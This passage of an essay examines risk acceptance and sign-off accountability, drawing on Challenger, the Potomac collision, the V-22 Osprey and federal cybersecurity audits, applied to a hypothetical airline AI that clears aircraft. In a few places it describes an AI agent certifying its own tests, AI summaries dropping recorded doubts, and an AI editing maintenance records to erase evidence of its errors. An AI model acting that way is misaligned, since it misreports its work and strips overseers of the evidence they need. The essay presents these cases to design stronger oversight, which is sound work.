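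Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, objected that the data did not support this limit. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion, in which one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The engineers still objected, but the managers reversed the advice. Joe Kilminster, a vice president, signed a one-page fax recommending the launch. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, later said he had refused to sign.

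In the fax, Kilminster warned that the O-rings would be 20 degrees colder than on the coldest earlier flight and would take longer to seal, and he described the temperature data as inconclusive. But he left out that only hours earlier Thiokol had advised against launching, and that its engineers had not changed their minds.

After the accident, a presidential commission chaired by William Rogers found that Marshall's director had heard about the dispute, but nobody had told Jesse Moore, the NASA official who made the final decision, or Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program. It also found that Marshall had placed a launch constraint on the boosters because of earlier O-ring damage and then waived it for six flights in a row. Moore and Aldrich did not know about those permitting overrides either.

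Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. The commission considered it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

Better evidence would have strengthened the engineers' case. That evening's discussion concentrated on flights with O-ring damage, and because damage had occurred in both warm and cold conditions, temperature did not seem to matter much. The pattern is far clearer when the undamaged flights are included, since the commission counted damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below.

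McDonald's refusal did not stop the launch, because somebody else could sign. The same could happen at the airline if a manager whose request is refused asks a deputy instead. The software should attach every refusal and its reason to any later request for the same aircraft.

### When the evidence is about an AI

Evidence about an AI can mislead a signer in similar ways. Commonly, a test result may not apply outside the conditions of the test. If inspections of 3,000 cleared aircraft find no wrong clearances, the 3/*n* rule supports an upper limit of 1 wrong clearance in 1,000, but only for clearances like those in the test.

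Suppose only 150 of the inspections took place in very cold weather. For cold-weather clearances alone, the same rule supports a limit of only 1 in 50. An AI that was wrong about 1 in 100 of them would still have more than a 1 in 5 chance of passing all 150 inspections. If the package gave only the overall result, a director in Alaska couldn't tell that the evidence for cold weather was weaker.

The source of the evidence matters too. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) considers an AI coding agent that fixes a security flaw and then writes tests that the fix passes. The tests are evidence about the behavior they exercise, but they do not necessarily show that the flaw is gone. Dykstra, a researcher at RTX BBN Technologies, warns that if the same agent also summarizes the results and certifies that they are sufficient, the result is polished self-attestation.

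Dykstra recommends separating the evidence from the system that benefits from it, and describes three ways to do so:

- Check the work against tests or tools that the AI did not write and cannot change.
- Keep the AI from controlling the approval rules, the logs or the record of what remains unknown.
- Have an independent person or tool try to prove the claim wrong.

A second AI isn't very independent of the first if it has the same instructions, tools and data. The airline could let the vendor's AI draft a package, but the hit rate should come from inspection records that the vendor can't edit. The chief inspector, not the vendor, should choose which cleared aircraft to inspect.

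Excluding the developer altogether would be a mistake, since developers often have information that nobody else does. Only Boeing knew about its test pilot's slow response. The airline's contract should therefore require the vendor to hand over all its test results, including the bad ones.

A third problem is that summaries can leave out doubts. A mechanic might write, "Slight noise from the pump, probably normal, couldn't check properly in the rain." An AI could shorten this to "Pump checked, no significant findings." That sounds reasonable, but the director reading it wouldn't know that the check was incomplete. Dykstra notes that current AI systems write about as fluently without good grounds as with them, so the director can't tell from the style whether a summary is well founded. People also write this way, as Kilminster's fax shows.

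It is better to shorten the routine material and copy expressions of doubt word for word than to give the signer a long package. The Nimrod's safety case was long, and the people who signed for it did not read it properly.

### Accountable partial understanding

Dykstra's broader proposal starts from the fact that nobody fully understands a complex AI system, including the person who signs for it. Partial understanding is acceptable if the organization makes clear what it knows, what it doesn't know and who is responsible for each. Dykstra calls this accountable partial understanding and sets six conditions:

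1. Each claim has a stated scope and explicit assumptions.
2. People can inspect the evidence without relying on the AI that made the claim.
3. A named person or role is responsible for the claim and for accepting the remaining uncertainty.
4. The remaining unknowns are visible.
5. The people who receive the information can act on it.
6. Somebody keeps the information current as the system changes.

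Ordinary risk acceptance does not guarantee any of this. Dykstra argues that it can become a ritual, with organizations signing without knowing what uncertainty they are accepting or what would change their assessment. A person with an approve button and a generated summary can become a "liability sink" who absorbs responsibility for a system they are in no position to challenge. This is close to Elish's "moral crumple zone", but Dykstra puts more emphasis on the information the person lacks.

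The most practical part of the proposal is a register of residual unknowns, which lists whatever nobody has tested, verified or explained. For the 737 MAX, one entry would have been the share of ordinary crews who could stop MCAS in time. Boeing and the FAA could have reduced that uncertainty with simulator tests.

A list of unknowns does not help if people can ignore it. BAE's "Open" and "Unclassified" labels amounted to such a list, and the ministry's team signed anyway. Dykstra therefore wants entries to have consequences, such as more testing, a limited deployment or a decision by someone more senior. The airline could bar the AI from clearing aircraft in very cold weather until mechanics had done enough inspections in those conditions.

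Auditors could test the arrangement by picking one past decision and trying to trace each claim to its evidence, its assumptions and a responsible person. They could also change something, such as a software component, and measure how long the organization takes to notice that its old evidence no longer applies.

A register also changes who can plead ignorance after an accident. The director can't claim to have been unaware of the missing cold-weather tests if the register listed them. But if the vendor withheld test results showing that the AI failed in the cold, much of the responsibility moves to the vendor.

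That gives people a reason to misuse the register. A vendor could list 200 unknowns so that it can claim to have warned of almost any accident. An organization under commercial pressure might record too few, as Dykstra acknowledges. The airline could limit the front page to the few unknowns that might change the decision, each with a person responsible for resolving it.

Dykstra presents the proposal as a framework, not a finished method, and leaves open how to measure whether an organization's partial understanding is accountable. A register can't include dangers that nobody has thought of, but it would have helped more in the three accidents, where somebody already knew about the danger or had good reason to look for it.

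### A one-page package for a held aircraft

For one of the director's two weekly requests, the package could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Release aircraft 47 for its 10 p.m. flight without testing or inspecting the pump |
| Hazard | The AI predicts that a hydraulic pump is wearing out. If it fails in flight, the aircraft could crash. |
| Risk | Serious. The chance of a crash is about 1 in 200,000. |
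| Evidence | Inspection records show that 1 in 20 of these holds is correct. |
| Assumptions | This pump is typical of those the AI flags. One faulty aircraft in 10,000 would crash (engineer's estimate, no direct data). |
| Not known | How well the AI judges this model of pump, which the airline began using in March. The chief inspector is responsible for finding out. |
| Options rejected | Wait for the test equipment, which arrives at 1 a.m. Wait for a full inspection, which would finish at 8 a.m. Use another aircraft, but none is available. |
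| Dissent | Mechanic on shift: "It sounds rough to me. I'd want it tested before it flies." |
| Cost of waiting | A three-hour delay for 150 passengers if the pump passes the test. No added danger. |
| Prepared and checked by | Maintenance manager on duty; chief inspector |
| Decision | Refuse, wait for the test, or release |

The mechanic's objection is also evidence. The 1-in-20 hit rate applies to held aircraft in general, and a pump that sounds rough is more likely than most to be worn. If half of the pumps that sound rough were worn, the chance of a crash would be 1 in 20,000, ten times the figure on the form. The rating would still be Serious, so a director who looked only at the rating would miss the difference.

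The director should wait for the test. Finding out whether the pump is sound is worth a three-hour delay, and the director can see this easily because the form shows the delay next to the objection. The choice would be harder if the equipment were three days away.

Mechanics should enter their own objections, in words the manager can't edit. If a mechanic has no objection, the form should record that the mechanic said so. Otherwise, a manager in a hurry could write "none" without asking.

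Letting the AI clear aircraft for a year requires a much longer file, with test results, the missing code analysis and the vendor's records. The chief operating officer could still start from one page, but someone has to check that it matches the file. That job suits the chief inspector, who isn't responsible for the timetable. The inspector should record which documents they read and what they checked, because QinetiQ's sign-off concealed that it had read none of BAE's reports.

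## Writing limits, expiry and monitoring into the acceptance

Suppose the airline's chief operating officer has agreed to let the AI clear aircraft by itself for a year. Six months later, the vendor has updated the model, the airline has started using a new type of pump, and half of the night-shift mechanics have left. The acceptance record is still on file, but it no longer describes the risk the airline is taking. To prevent this, the record has to state what the acceptance covers, when it ends and what would end it sooner.

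### Five clauses

The chief operating officer's acceptance could contain these limits:

| Clause | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Version 4.2 of the model with its current settings and data, a working pressure sensor on every aircraft, and at least four mechanics on each shift |
| Permitted use | Clearing aircraft that have one of two listed pump models, at temperatures above 10°F |
| End date | June 30. The software stops clearing aircraft that day unless the chief operating officer has signed again. |
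| Monitoring | Mechanics inspect the pumps on 10 randomly chosen cleared aircraft a day, and the chief inspector reviews the results every week. |
| Cancellation | Two wrong clearances in a month, or any change to the configuration |

The configuration includes people and equipment as well as software. If the risk estimate assumes that a mechanic will answer the sensor's alarm, losing the mechanic can matter as much as changing the model. The permitted use should match the evidence, which is weak for very cold weather.

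The AI should be switched off when the acceptance expires, unless it has been renewed. Similarly, under a minimum equipment list, an aircraft with an overdue repair cannot fly without an extension. If the airline's software only sent a reminder on June 30, the AI would probably keep clearing aircraft while everyone was busy. Switching it off is disruptive, so the airline should start the renewal a month early and have mechanics ready to clear aircraft themselves.

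The FAA asks for a monitoring plan that states who will track the risk, how often, for how long and with what data. Suppose the airline has accepted a rate of 1 wrong clearance in 1,000, and mechanics do ten inspections a day, or about 300 a month. If the AI performs as expected, the mechanics have a 4 percent chance of finding two or more wrong clearances in a month, so an alarm set at two would go off falsely about once every two years. If the AI's error rate is ten times higher, the chance rises to 80 percent.

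But at 88 clearances a day, an AI that had become ten times worse would wrongly clear about 26 aircraft in that month. Monitoring is therefore a poor way to handle a change the airline knows about in advance. A planned model update should cancel the acceptance before the new version clears any aircraft, so that the inspections are needed only to detect changes nobody noticed.

### Accepting a risk by doing nothing

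These clauses depend on a signed acceptance, but organizations often discover a danger in something they are already doing. Under the FAA's policy, managers who let such an operation continue have accepted the risk by default, even if they don't sign.

The rule prevents a manager from avoiding responsibility for a hazard by leaving the memo unsigned. It also describes the situation accurately, because passengers face the same danger whether or not the manager has signed.

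However, the rule doesn't make anyone decide. A manager who lets an operation continue accepts the existing risk either indefinitely or until new safeguards are fully in place. In the second case, if the safeguards are five years late, the acceptance lasts five years longer, because missing the deadline does not by itself end it. For the most serious issues, FAA staff must report the delay, justify a new deadline and say whether they recommend further action.

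The FAA is also vague about who has accepted the risk. If an operation continues after someone identifies a hazard, the risk is "inherently accepted by management officials and/or the FAA". The agency can therefore accept a risk that no particular official has accepted, which makes it unclear who is accountable.

### The collision near Washington

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted route along the river's east bank, and the jet was descending toward runway 33.

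According to the National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter over the riverbank at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach. The gap was smaller farther out over the river. The FAA had first published the helicopter route chart in 1986 and had not significantly changed the layout of the routes since.

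There had been many warnings:

| Warning | The FAA's response |
|---|---|
| After a near miss in 2013, tower controllers proposed moving Route 4 away from the approach to runway 33. | The route stayed. The NTSB could not obtain any record of the request or of an answer. |
| In 2022, controllers proposed marking three collision hotspots on the chart, including the area where the aircraft later collided. | It declined, because it used hotspots only for traffic on the ground. |
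| From October 2021 to December 2024, airliners and helicopters came within one nautical mile and 400 vertical feet of each other 15,214 times. | It did not routinely add up such data before the collision. |
| From June 2022 to May 2025, an automated system flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport. | Its reviewers classified none as a near midair collision. |

Some of the FAA's monitoring had looked reassuring. The Washington airport did not stand out in analyses that combined all the traffic at each airport. Airliners there received 13.9 instructions per 10,000 flights from their collision-avoidance systems, below the national average of 21.7. But the systems do not give these instructions to descending airliners below 900 feet, so the rate could not show how dangerous Route 4 was close to the runway. A monitoring plan has to measure the specific hazard that somebody accepted,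 where it occurs.

FAA rules required regional directors to review helicopter charts every year. The agency could not produce records of any reviews of the Washington chart, and the NTSB found no evidence that they had taken place. The routes stayed open whether or not anyone reviewed the chart. If the chart had been set to expire without a new signature, a director would have had to renew it or close the routes. The director might still have signed without looking, but the signature would have shown who renewed it.

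In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB blames the FAA for placing Route 4 so close to the approach, failing to review the route and failing to act on recommendations. It also cites failures by the helicopter crew, the tower team and the Army. It does not identify an official who accepted the route's risk.

The FAA's default rule took effect about two months after the collision, because the agency signed the policy in September 2023 but gave its offices 18 months to prepare. Even if the rule is applied to Route 4, it is unclear whether the FAA had accepted the risk. Under one passage, acceptance occurs when managers have seen the results of a risk assessment and let the operation continue, so a manager who had never seen an assessment of Route 4 could claim to have accepted nothing. Under another, it is enough that somebody identified the hazard, which the controllers had done by 2013.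 On that reading the FAA had accepted the risk for more than 11 years, but it is unclear which official had done so.

The Army's own investigation left a similar gap. Funk (2026) reports in *Army finds systemic failures behind DC midair collision* that the Army assigned responsibility broadly, not to individuals. Tim Lilley, a former Black Hawk pilot whose son was the jet's first officer, asked who was responsible for the decisions that let the risks persist.

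A better default rule would assign every hazard report to a named official with a deadline to respond. If the official missed the deadline, a restriction chosen beforehand would take effect. For Route 4, this could have meant closing the stretch beside the airport whenever runway 33 was in use, as the NTSB urged after the collision. In 2024, runway 33 took about 7 percent of landings when jets were arriving from the south, so the restriction would have applied fairly rarely. Police and medical helicopters would still have needed another route at those times.

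The investigation also offers some evidence that having to write down a reason can change a decision. On the night of the collision, one controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes. Until 2023, the tower's supervisor had to log when and why the two positions were combined. The NTSB believes the tower's decision to drop this requirement made supervisors less likely to consider the risk. It did not measure the effect, but was convinced enough to recommend such logs for every FAA tower.

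The controllers' proposals could disappear because nobody had to answer them. By contrast, the NTSB classifies each reply to its own recommendations as acceptable or unacceptable. By September 2026, it had found 11 of the FAA's 33 replies about the collision unacceptable (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB*). The board cannot force the FAA to act, but anyone can see which recommendations are in dispute.

### The V-22 Osprey

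Better records alone would not have solved the problem, as the V-22 Osprey shows. The Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy all fly the Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an airplane. Four fatal accidents since 2022 have killed 20 service members. Unlike the risk of Route 4, many of the aircraft's hazards were in a formal database, some for more than a decade.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 79 risk assessments the program had identified since 2010. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) and testimony by one of its directors, Moldafsky (2026), in *Osprey Aircraft*, give their status in June 2025:

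| Status | Assessments | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 45 | The program considered its response complete |
| Open | 19 | The program had identified the risk but had not yet analyzed it or responded with a safeguard |
| Monitored | 15 | The program was studying trends before choosing a response |

Six of the monitored risks, such as bird strikes, affect military aircraft in general, and the program had accepted them for its entire life. The other 28 open and monitored risks had a median age of about nine years, and 17 of them had been unresolved for 6 to 14 years.

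#### Who accepted the risks

The 28 risks were all rated Serious or Medium. Under the Pentagon's rules, a program executive officer should have accepted each Serious risk with the user representative's agreement, and the program manager should have accepted each Medium one. Moldafsky does not name anyone who did so. The status labels do not show whether anyone did, because they describe progress in responding to a risk. An official could have formally accepted a risk that the program still listed as open.

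Flying with a risk that nobody had accepted broke the rule that acceptance must come before exposure, and any risk that had been accepted had still gone unfixed for nine years. Over that time, several of the officials entitled to accept it have probably left the job. Each new official should have to accept the program's existing risks again within about a month of starting, on a form that states how old each risk is.

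The people flying the aircraft did not always know about the risks. In November 2023, an Air Force Osprey crashed off Japan after a gearbox failed, killing all eight people on board. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that engineers suspected a flaw in the metal of a gear. The Navy's aviation command, NAVAIR, had known about the risk from such flaws for over a decade. Investigators faulted the program for not passing on the findings of earlier gearbox assessments. Operators cannot refuse a risk or train crews to respond to it if they don't know about it.

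After a later pause, the military resumed flying with better information about the danger, but the danger remained. The Air Current reports an estimate of up to seven catastrophic failures per million flight hours from these flaws. At that rate, an aircraft that flew 10,000 hours would have about a 7 percent chance of such a failure.

#### Why the fixes stalled

Officials told GAO that engineering solutions were difficult and that funding priorities kept shifting. The three services also had fleets of very different sizes (348 Ospreys in the Marine Corps, 52 in the Air Force and 29 in the Navy), which made it harder to agree on who would pay for changes and when aircraft would be available. Nobody continuously reviewed whether each fix was meeting its milestones.

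Osprey units listed undertrained maintainers and inexperienced crews among their main safety concerns, but the program left these risks out of its process because the services control training and personnel. That division works poorly for an aircraft whose accidents often combine a mechanical failure with a human mistake. An airline that assessed its AI but left mechanics' workloads to another department would have the same gap.

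The planned fixes will also take years. The Navy aims to finish fitting gears made of cleaner steel, along with vibration monitoring, by 2033, and plans to finish redesigning another part of the drive system by 2034 (Southern Maryland Chronicle, 2025). If officials accept the present risk "until the fix is complete", they accept it for most of a decade.

A fixed end date for the acceptance would help, but its expiry should not automatically ground the aircraft whenever a fix is late. After the crash off Japan, the military grounded the whole fleet for more than three months, leaving troops without transport. If the only alternative to renewal is a grounding like that, officials will renew automatically. It would be better to send each renewal to a more senior official and require new limits on flying until the fix is made, such as staying closer to places where an aircraft with a gearbox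 warning could land.

#### The accident record and the limits of the audit

In fiscal years 2023 and 2024, the Marine Corps averaged 13.93 serious Osprey accidents per 100,000 flight hours, compared with 8.58 over the previous eight years. The Air Force's average rose from 50.58 to 88.74. These figures cover accidents that killed or badly injured someone, destroyed an aircraft or caused at least $600,000 in damage. The Navy had no such accidents with its own Ospreys through 2024.

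The unresolved risks did not necessarily cause the increase. It is based on 18 accidents in two years, so chance could explain part of it. Of the 242 causes that investigators reported for serious accidents, 138 were human error and only 73 were failures of parts or materials. A count of unresolved assessments also doesn't distinguish minor hazards from deadly ones.

The Navy's own review, which NAVAIR began in 2023 and published in December 2025, links known risks to mishaps more directly. Seven of the Osprey's 12 most serious mishaps in the previous four years involved failed parts that the program had already identified as risks but had not dealt with in time (Defense One, 2025). The Navy also found that the aircraft's cumulative risk had been growing since it entered service.

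NAVAIR nevertheless concluded that the Osprey is airworthy "under established controls", and says it is strengthening those controls to set clear risk thresholds. The two findings are compatible if total risk has grown but remains tolerable. Judging that requires a limit on total risk, but the Southern Maryland Chronicle reports that the Navy found no standard for cumulative risk.

The Navy's review recommended a steering board that would report to top officials every year, according to Military Times (2025). The Pentagon agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations, which included assigning clear responsibility for resolving known risks. All five were still open in July 2026.

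### Thirty small risks

An invented fleet shows how risks that look acceptable one at a time can add up. Each of its 100 aircraft has 30 independent hazards, and each hazard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the aircraft during its lifetime. The chance that an aircraft escapes all 30 is 0.999 multiplied by itself 30 times, so its chance of destruction is

1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 0.03, or about 3 percent.

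The expected loss across the fleet is therefore about three aircraft, and the chance of losing at least one is about 95 percent. Officials might have carefully examined and accepted each of the 30 hazards without anyone accepting the combined expected loss of about three aircraft.

Splitting the risk also affects who signs. If each of 30 hazards were slightly less likely than 1 in 1,000, the military matrix would rate each one Serious, and a program executive officer could accept it. Their combined probability of almost 3 percent would be rated High, which needs a more senior signer. The program executive officer could therefore accept a High risk by signing for the 30 hazards separately, without breaking any rule about individual hazards.

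Delaying fixes also adds to expected losses. If the danger is spread evenly over a 25-year service life, the fleet would lose about one aircraft if all 30 hazards were left unresolved for nine years. An official asked to approve another year's delay could compare the losses expected in that year with the cost of a faster fix.

Even if the hazards are not independent, the chance that at least one of them destroys an aircraft is at most the sum of the separate chances, or 3 percent, if those estimates are correct. The greater danger is that engineers estimated each hazard as though everything else on the aircraft worked. A worn pump or a broken alarm may be harmless on its own, but the two together could be deadly.

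The airline could face the same problem with its AI. Its standing authorization for tested pumps carries about a 0.2 percent chance of a crash each year. If the airline wrote ten similar authorizations for brakes, doors and other parts, the combined chance of a crash would be about 2 percent a year. That is roughly the same risk as releasing every aircraft held for a suspected pump fault without testing.

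To prevent this, the airline should keep a running total, and its board should set a limit on that total. Anyone who asked for a new acceptance would have to show how much it would add, and the rating of the new total would determine who signed. If the total exceeded the limit, the airline would have to fix an existing hazard before accepting another.

This works only for risks that have been quantified. The airline has no failure probability for many of the AI's functions, and leaving them out would make the total look lower than it is. It should list these unquantified risks beside the total and limit how many can be open at once. The EU's AI Act also requires an overall judgment. Van Lier and colleagues point out that providers of high-risk AI must judge both the remaining risk of each hazard and the overall remaining risk acceptable, but that the Act does not fully settle how to do so.

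### Which changes should void an acceptance

In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier and colleagues argue that likelihood and severity alone cannot show that a risk is limited. Assessors must also consider how many people are exposed and how vulnerable they are, how long the harm would last, whether anyone could reverse it, what resources the system has, and whether small risks could accumulate. A frequent failure may be tolerable if people can easily repair the damage, while a rare but irreversible catastrophe may not be.

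Whether the risk is justified depends on who bears it, who has the power to accept it, and who can get protection or compensation. The paper adds that people may put up with a technology only because they lack information or alternatives, so their acceptance does not show that its risks are ethically acceptable.

The paper gives no list of changes that should void an acceptance, but its conditions suggest several:

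| What changes | Example at the airline | Why the old acceptance no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The vendor retrains it | The test results describe a different system |
| Its tools or permissions | The AI can now edit maintenance records | It can cause new kinds of harm |
| Its surroundings | The airline starts flying to Alaska in winter | The evidence may not apply there |
| A safeguard | The airline cuts the night shift from four mechanics to two | A stopping override is less likely to come in time |
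| The people exposed | The AI starts clearing air ambulances | Nobody has considered the risk to patients |
| The evidence | The vendor finds an error in its tests | The signer accepted a risk that was larger than stated |

New tools deserve particular attention because they can be added without changing the model, so an acceptance that listed only the model's version number would not show the change. An AI that can only clear aircraft might make a mistake that a mechanic later finds in the maintenance records. If the AI can also edit those records, it could remove the evidence the mechanic needs.

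Some changes are too small to matter, such as a new font on the supervisor's screen. The chief inspector should decide which ones qualify, since the vendor has an interest in calling every update minor. The inspector should also compare each new version with the one the signer accepted, not just with the previous version. If each monthly update made wrong clearances 10 percent more common, no single update would look alarming, but wrong clearances would be about three times as common after a year.

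Frequent updates are harder to handle because mechanics need 34 days of inspections to show that fewer than 1 clearance in 1,000 is wrong. A vendor that updated the model every month would replace each version before the mechanics had finished checking it. The chief operating officer would also have to sign 12 acceptances a year, each based on incomplete evidence, and might soon stop reading them.

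The airline could ask the vendor to combine routine updates into two releases a year. It could also keep records of aircraft that mechanics have already inspected and test each new version on those records before using it. This might take an hour instead of a month, but the vendor must not have trained the model on those records, and the aircraft in them must resemble those the airline flies now. The airline could install an urgent security fix before the tests were complete if mechanics cleared the aircraft until then.

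None of this works if the vendor can change the model without telling anyone, which is possible when the AI runs on the vendor's computers. The contract should let the airline stay on a fixed version and require the vendor to give notice of any change. The airline's software should also check the version each day and stop the clearances if it doesn't match the acceptance record.

A system that keeps learning has no fixed version to accept. Van Lier and colleagues propose introducing learning robots gradually, starting in organizations such as hospitals and museums where several people can oversee them. The organization would work out an "authorized envelope" of behavior that the robots may learn, and the robots would have to stay inside that envelope when they moved into private homes. If risk acceptance used the same approach, the signer would accept the envelope instead of a particular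 version. The acceptance would end if a robot left the envelope or if somebody wanted to widen it.

The proposal is untested, and the authors leave open how it would apply to systems based on large language models. A robot's envelope is easier to describe because its body limits what it can do. A software agent that can write and run its own programs has far fewer natural limits, so the airline would have to impose them by restricting the agent's tools and access.

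When an acceptance lapses, the airline should go back to the previous version of the AI only if that version's own acceptance has not expired and its conditions still hold. That acceptance covered particular pumps, mechanics and weather, which may have changed since. If the airline can't go back to that version, mechanics should clear the aircraft until somebody with the right authority has accepted the risk of the new arrangement.

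## Testing whether a sign-off is real

The airline could follow every rule described so far and still have a director of maintenance who signs everything. Its acceptance records would be complete, so an auditor needs other evidence that the sign-off affects decisions. The closest large-scale precedent is US government cybersecurity, where officials have signed for remaining risk for more than 20 years and auditors have checked their work.

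### Permission to run a computer system

Before a federal agency starts using a computer system, a senior official, called the authorizing official, must accept its residual risk. Staff rate the system, choose safeguards and have someone independent test them. They then send the results to the authorizing official, who can refuse or grant an authorization to operate. At the State Department, an authorization lasts three years or until the system changes significantly.

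DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with Security Requirements* (2023), by the Pentagon's inspector general, covered five military systems that ran on commercial cloud services. Two other government reviews had already approved each service. The authorizing officials still had to read the documents behind those approvals, including the provider's list of unfixed weaknesses, and judge what they meant for their own systems. None of the five could show that they had reviewed everything required:

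| System | The official's explanation |
|---|---|
| Army explosives safety | Did not know of the requirement and believed the earlier reviews had covered the risk |
| Navy resource planning | Relied on the earlier reviews and on scans of the Navy's own system, which could not detect weaknesses in the cloud service |
| Air Force shared service | Reported reading the documents before the first approval but had no evidence of it, and did not read later monitoring reports |
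| Air Force Cloud One | Relied on internal scans after granting the approval |
| Marine Corps MarineNet | Did not ask for the documents |

All five relied on someone else's check, as the people who signed for the Nimrod had done. The cloud services had significant unfixed weaknesses at the time. The inspector general suspected a wider problem, but the auditors did not choose the systems at random, so the result can't show how common it is. The audit also doesn't show that any official would have refused to sign off after reading the documents.

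Auditors have found incomplete requests elsewhere in the Pentagon. On its Advana data platform, 26 of 29 users with special privileges had received access without an accurate and complete request form, according to MeriTalk. ExecutiveGov reports that some firms that assess contractors' cybersecurity also won authorization despite gaps in their applications. Missing paperwork is weaker evidence than an overlooked danger, since the decision may still have been sound, but it shows that someone approved a request without requiring all the documents.

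### When a refusal changes nothing

GAO found that in June 2021 the State Department had no authorization for 276 of its 494 systems, or 56 percent. All of them were critical to the department's missions. The department's rules required staff to disconnect any system without an authorization.

The signer in this case was fairly strict. Officials told GAO that the department's chief information officer would not fully authorize a system until its owners had reduced its more serious weaknesses to an acceptable level. The officials blamed the backlog on shortages of money and staff, the pandemic, and bureaus that put other work first.

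Withholding approval did not switch a system off, so the department ran much of its technology on risk accepted by default. An auditor who looked only at how often the signer refused might have been impressed. The auditor also has to check what happened to the system after each refusal.

State later reported authorizing about 72 percent of its systems but did not give GAO verifiable evidence. In January 2026, GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2026) still listed the problem as open while GAO reviewed new evidence from the department.

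The Air Force enforced its training rule more strictly than its rule on authorizations. According to DoD OIG's *Management Advisory Regarding the Air Force's Compliance* (2022), officials said that software quarantined users who missed the annual security course, cutting off their network access the next day. Program managers were supposed to recommend removing systems that had no valid authorization, but some systems were running without one in September 2021. The Air Force planned to approve them all by mid-April 2022, but some still had no valid authorization that June.

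Federal News Network reports that an older audit of the Department of Homeland Security found 136 programs running on expired authorizations. These cases are a good reason for the airline to have software enforce its expiry dates instead of a manager.

### Signing under pressure

Clearing a backlog quickly can produce approvals of little value. After a breach exposed the data of more than 20 million people, the US government's personnel office ran a "sprint" in 2016 to bring its authorizations up to date. Auditors later found "significant problems" with the packages that staff prepared during the sprint, according to GovConWire's *2 Years After Massive Data Breach, OPM Still Vulnerable* (2017).

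A fixed launch date creates similar pressure. HealthCare.gov, the federal health insurance website, opened on October 1, 2013. Teresa Fryer, chief information security officer at the agency responsible for the site, had recommended against authorizing it because of uncertainty about the risks. CBS News' *Security chief* reports that officials overruled her and issued a temporary authorization. Fryer signed a document about the decision, but she told the House Oversight Committee, whose majority opposed the health care law, that she was only acknowledging the level of risk and did not agree with going ahead.

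Another official, Henry Chao, signed the memo that recommended a six-month authorization. Chao later said he had not known about some of the risks and had not written much of the memo himself, according to Nextgov's *HealthCare.gov launched with security risks, documents show* (2013).

Overruling Fryer may still have been reasonable. She later said that the site had passed security testing and that she would recommend extending its authorization, although GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2014) called for further action on weaknesses in security and privacy. But a count of the signatures would have included one from a person who wanted to refuse and another from a person who did not know all the risks. The airline's form should make each signer choose between "I agree", "I disagree" and "I have read this but am not deciding".

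Even an unambiguous signature may add little protection. In June 2025, a former member of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration cost-cutting team, asked the Social Security Administration to copy a database of personal details on more than 300 million people. An internal risk form included a warning that unauthorized access would have a "catastrophic impact". In July, the agency's chief information officer, Aram Moghaddassi, also formerly of DOGE, authorized use of the copy. He wrote that "the business need is higher than the security risk" and accepted all the risks, according to Michigan Public's *Whistleblower says Trump officials copied millions of Social Security numbers* (2025).

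This acceptance had a named signer, formal authority and a written warning. But staff had apparently copied the data in late June, before Moghaddassi accepted the risk. According to FedScoop, Charles Borges, the agency's chief data officer, also alleges in a complaint that officials under Moghaddassi's direction gave themselves permission to make the copy.

The agency disputes the complaint. Its commissioner, Bisignano (2025), told the Senate that the data was on a secure, monitored server, that nobody had gained unauthorized access, and that staff had followed the standard process. In January 2026, the administration admitted in court that DOGE had shared Social Security data, an admission Rep. Larson's office calls a reversal. Whoever is right about security, an auditor should compare the date of an acceptance with the date the exposure began, and check whether the signer was independent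 of the people who wanted the approval.

### The Pentagon's replacement process

In September 2025, the Department of War announced a five-phase Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace its existing framework (Department of War, 2025). The department complained that the old framework relied too heavily on "static checklists and manual processes" and slowed the delivery of equipment (Breaking Defense, 2025). The new one is supposed to replace "snapshot in time" assessments with automated, continuous monitoring.

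Live data should help when a system has changed since somebody approved it. But it won't help if the signer ignores it, and the officials in the 2023 cloud audit could already read monthly monitoring reports. Faster approval would also make careless approval easier unless the department measures how well its officials decide.

These audits identify ways a sign-off can fail, but they can't establish how much harm sign-offs prevent because none of them compares systems that have a signer with similar systems that don't. Finance offers a somewhat better comparison because new laws introduced personal accountability on known dates.

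### Personal accountability in finance

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required chief executives and chief financial officers to personally certify their companies' accounts. An executive who willfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison.

*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) compared how companies manipulated their profits before and after the act. Manipulation through accounting estimates, such as how many customers would fail to pay, fell after 2002. But manipulation through business decisions, such as cutting research to improve that year's profit, increased. Executives seem to have switched to a method that was harder to detect and to challenge.

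Similarly, if releasing a held aircraft requires three senior people, airline staff might instead persuade the vendor to make the AI place fewer holds. An auditor should therefore check whether the overall danger fell, not just whether people made fewer requests.

The study can't isolate the effect of the signature, because the act also tightened the supervision of auditors and required companies to assess their financial controls. The scandals may also have made executives more careful.

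In June 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear to their recent accounts, which provided a narrower test. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found no significant market reaction to the certifications. But Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, found share-price gains among 42 banking companies, whose finances are often hard for outsiders to judge. Share prices can indicate whether investors learned something from a signature, but not whether the signer took more care.

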